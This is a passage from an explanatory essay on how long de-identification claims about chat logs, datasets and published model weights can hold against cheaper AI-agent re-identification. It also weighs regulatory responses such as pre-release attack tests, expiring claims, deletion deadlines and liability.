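Suppose an attempt to re-identify someone costs $2, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a name is worth $100 to a fraudster. Trying everyone would become profitable after 1.2 years if the cost of an attempt fell 13-fold a year, or after about 4 years if it fell 2.1-fold a year. If a name were worth only $1, it would take about 3 years or 10 years. On these assumptions, being of little interest to fraudsters protects people for longer, but not permanently. Lermen and colleagues suggest several groups that might want names in bulk, including advertisers who could link forum posts to customer profiles and criminals who personalise scams.

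A large file will also include some people who are targets. If one user in 5,000 is hiding from a violent former partner, a file on a million users contains 200 such people. Altman and colleagues make a similar point about diversity, noting that belonging to a political party is a harmless fact about most Americans but can be dangerous for someone living under an authoritarian government.

### What a developer can take back

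How long a de-identification claim has to hold depends on what the company can do when it fails. A company that still has its logs can delete them, edit them again or restrict access, so its claim only has to last until the next check. But Altman and colleagues warn that destroying data does not remove the risk from earlier sharing or use. If the company has already trained a model on the logs, whatever the model memorised stays in it even after the logs are deleted.

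Once other people have copies of the data, the developer depends on their cooperation. PCAST's example was Snapchat, whose pictures disappear from the recipient's phone after a few seconds. The company promised to delete expired pictures from its own servers but was careful not to promise that recipients had made no copies, and its success encouraged others to build apps for copying the pictures. A developer that licenses chat logs to others is in a similar position when the licence ends.

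Published data can spread within days. Lermen and colleagues cite an Internet Archive copy of the page for Anthropic's interviews, saved three days after the interviews were released. A de-identification claim about published data therefore has to hold for as long as exposure could hurt the people in it. The US government sets that period at 72 years for census records, and nobody can forecast re-identification methods that far ahead.

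A model that runs only on the developer's servers is more like logs that a company still holds, because the developer can add filters, retrain the model or retire it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and people can try new extraction methods on them for as long as copies exist. A model usually memorises only part of its training data, so it may expose fewer people than the dataset would, though the developer may not know which people.

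### What regulators could require

Regulators could make a privacy claim depend on an attack test before release. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether AI agents can identify people in a dataset before anyone publishes it, since publication can't be undone. Of the options here, only this one can stop a bad release before it happens. A chatbot company is well placed to run such a test because it can often check the agents' guesses against account details.

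At $1 to $4 per attempt, a test on 1,000 users would cost $1,000 to $4,000. If every attempt failed, the true re-identification rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a file of one million. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes, which would cost $300,000 to $1.2 million. The main objection is that passing is weak evidence about later attacks. The test also creates a privacy risk, because the agent sends details about real users to search engines. And a company might choose a weak attacker, so the regulator would have to specify how strong the models must be and which tools they can use.

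If a de-identification claim expired automatically, a company could not go on treating its data as anonymous without ever checking them again. HHS notes in its HIPAA guidance that some experts already issue time-limited certifications, based on how they expect computing power and outside data to change, although the law does not require them to. The faster price estimates suggest a term of a year or two for free text, and a regulator could allow longer for a short table of coarse facts. Renewal would burden small organisations. A more basic objection is that any term is a guess, and a company may take it as permission to ignore a new attack until the term ends. The regulator would therefore need the power to end a claim early.

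Renewing a de-identification claim means little without a new test. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice. Altman and colleagues describe a stricter system in American research on human subjects, where ethics boards review long studies at least once a year and consider any new information about the risks. If a study goes beyond what participants agreed to, the researchers have to ask for consent again. In 2016, Altman and colleagues found that most companies and government agencies began collecting data without a comparable procedure for long-term review.

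A yearly test of chat logs would detect new risks from both better attacks and the growth of users' records. Its cost should fall as AI gets cheaper, since the tester uses the same models as the attacker. But a failed test only helps if whoever holds the logs can act on it. A company can delete logs it still has, but if it has published them, it can do little more than warn people.

Setting a deletion deadline does not require predicting future attacks. PCAST expected organisations to keep more data for longer unless government policy stopped them, because storage keeps getting cheaper and old data can turn out to be valuable. It suggested that government set retention rules for itself and the industries it regulates, and described labels that could attach a destruction date to each piece of data. If a company receives the same number of chats every day, deleting them after 30 days instead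 of five years means it holds about a sixtieth as many, so a thief would get far less.

A company can also delete all data older than a year without knowing whom they describe, which avoids one of PCAST's objections to deletion. PCAST acknowledged that deletion hurts long-term research and future historians. It also hurts people who later need the logs as evidence in court. PCAST's doubt about stray copies still applies.

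PCAST also suggested that government encourage stricter liability for companies whose data, including archived data, harm individuals. It expected companies to respond by keeping less data or protecting it better. Unlike a ban on re-identification, which punishes the person who does it, liability would make the company pay when its de-identification claim fails, even if no one had tested for that kind of attack.

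But victims seldom win damages. Altman and colleagues explain that many American courts refuse damages when a breach has only raised the risk of future harm, and that victims often cannot prove which disclosure hurt them. Suppose a company's file exposes 2,000 people and each is owed $5,000. The company would owe $10 million in total, but if only one victim in 50 can prove the source, it pays $200,000. Legislators could set a fixed sum for each person identified, with no need to prove a loss, but victims would still have to show where the information came from.

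Open-ended liability could also persuade hospitals and universities to stop sharing useful data, which is the loss Yakowitz feared. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting holders that tested their data and restricted access to it. They would find it harder to deal with companies that no longer exist. A start-up that publishes its users' chats in 2026 may have closed by the time someone can identify those users.
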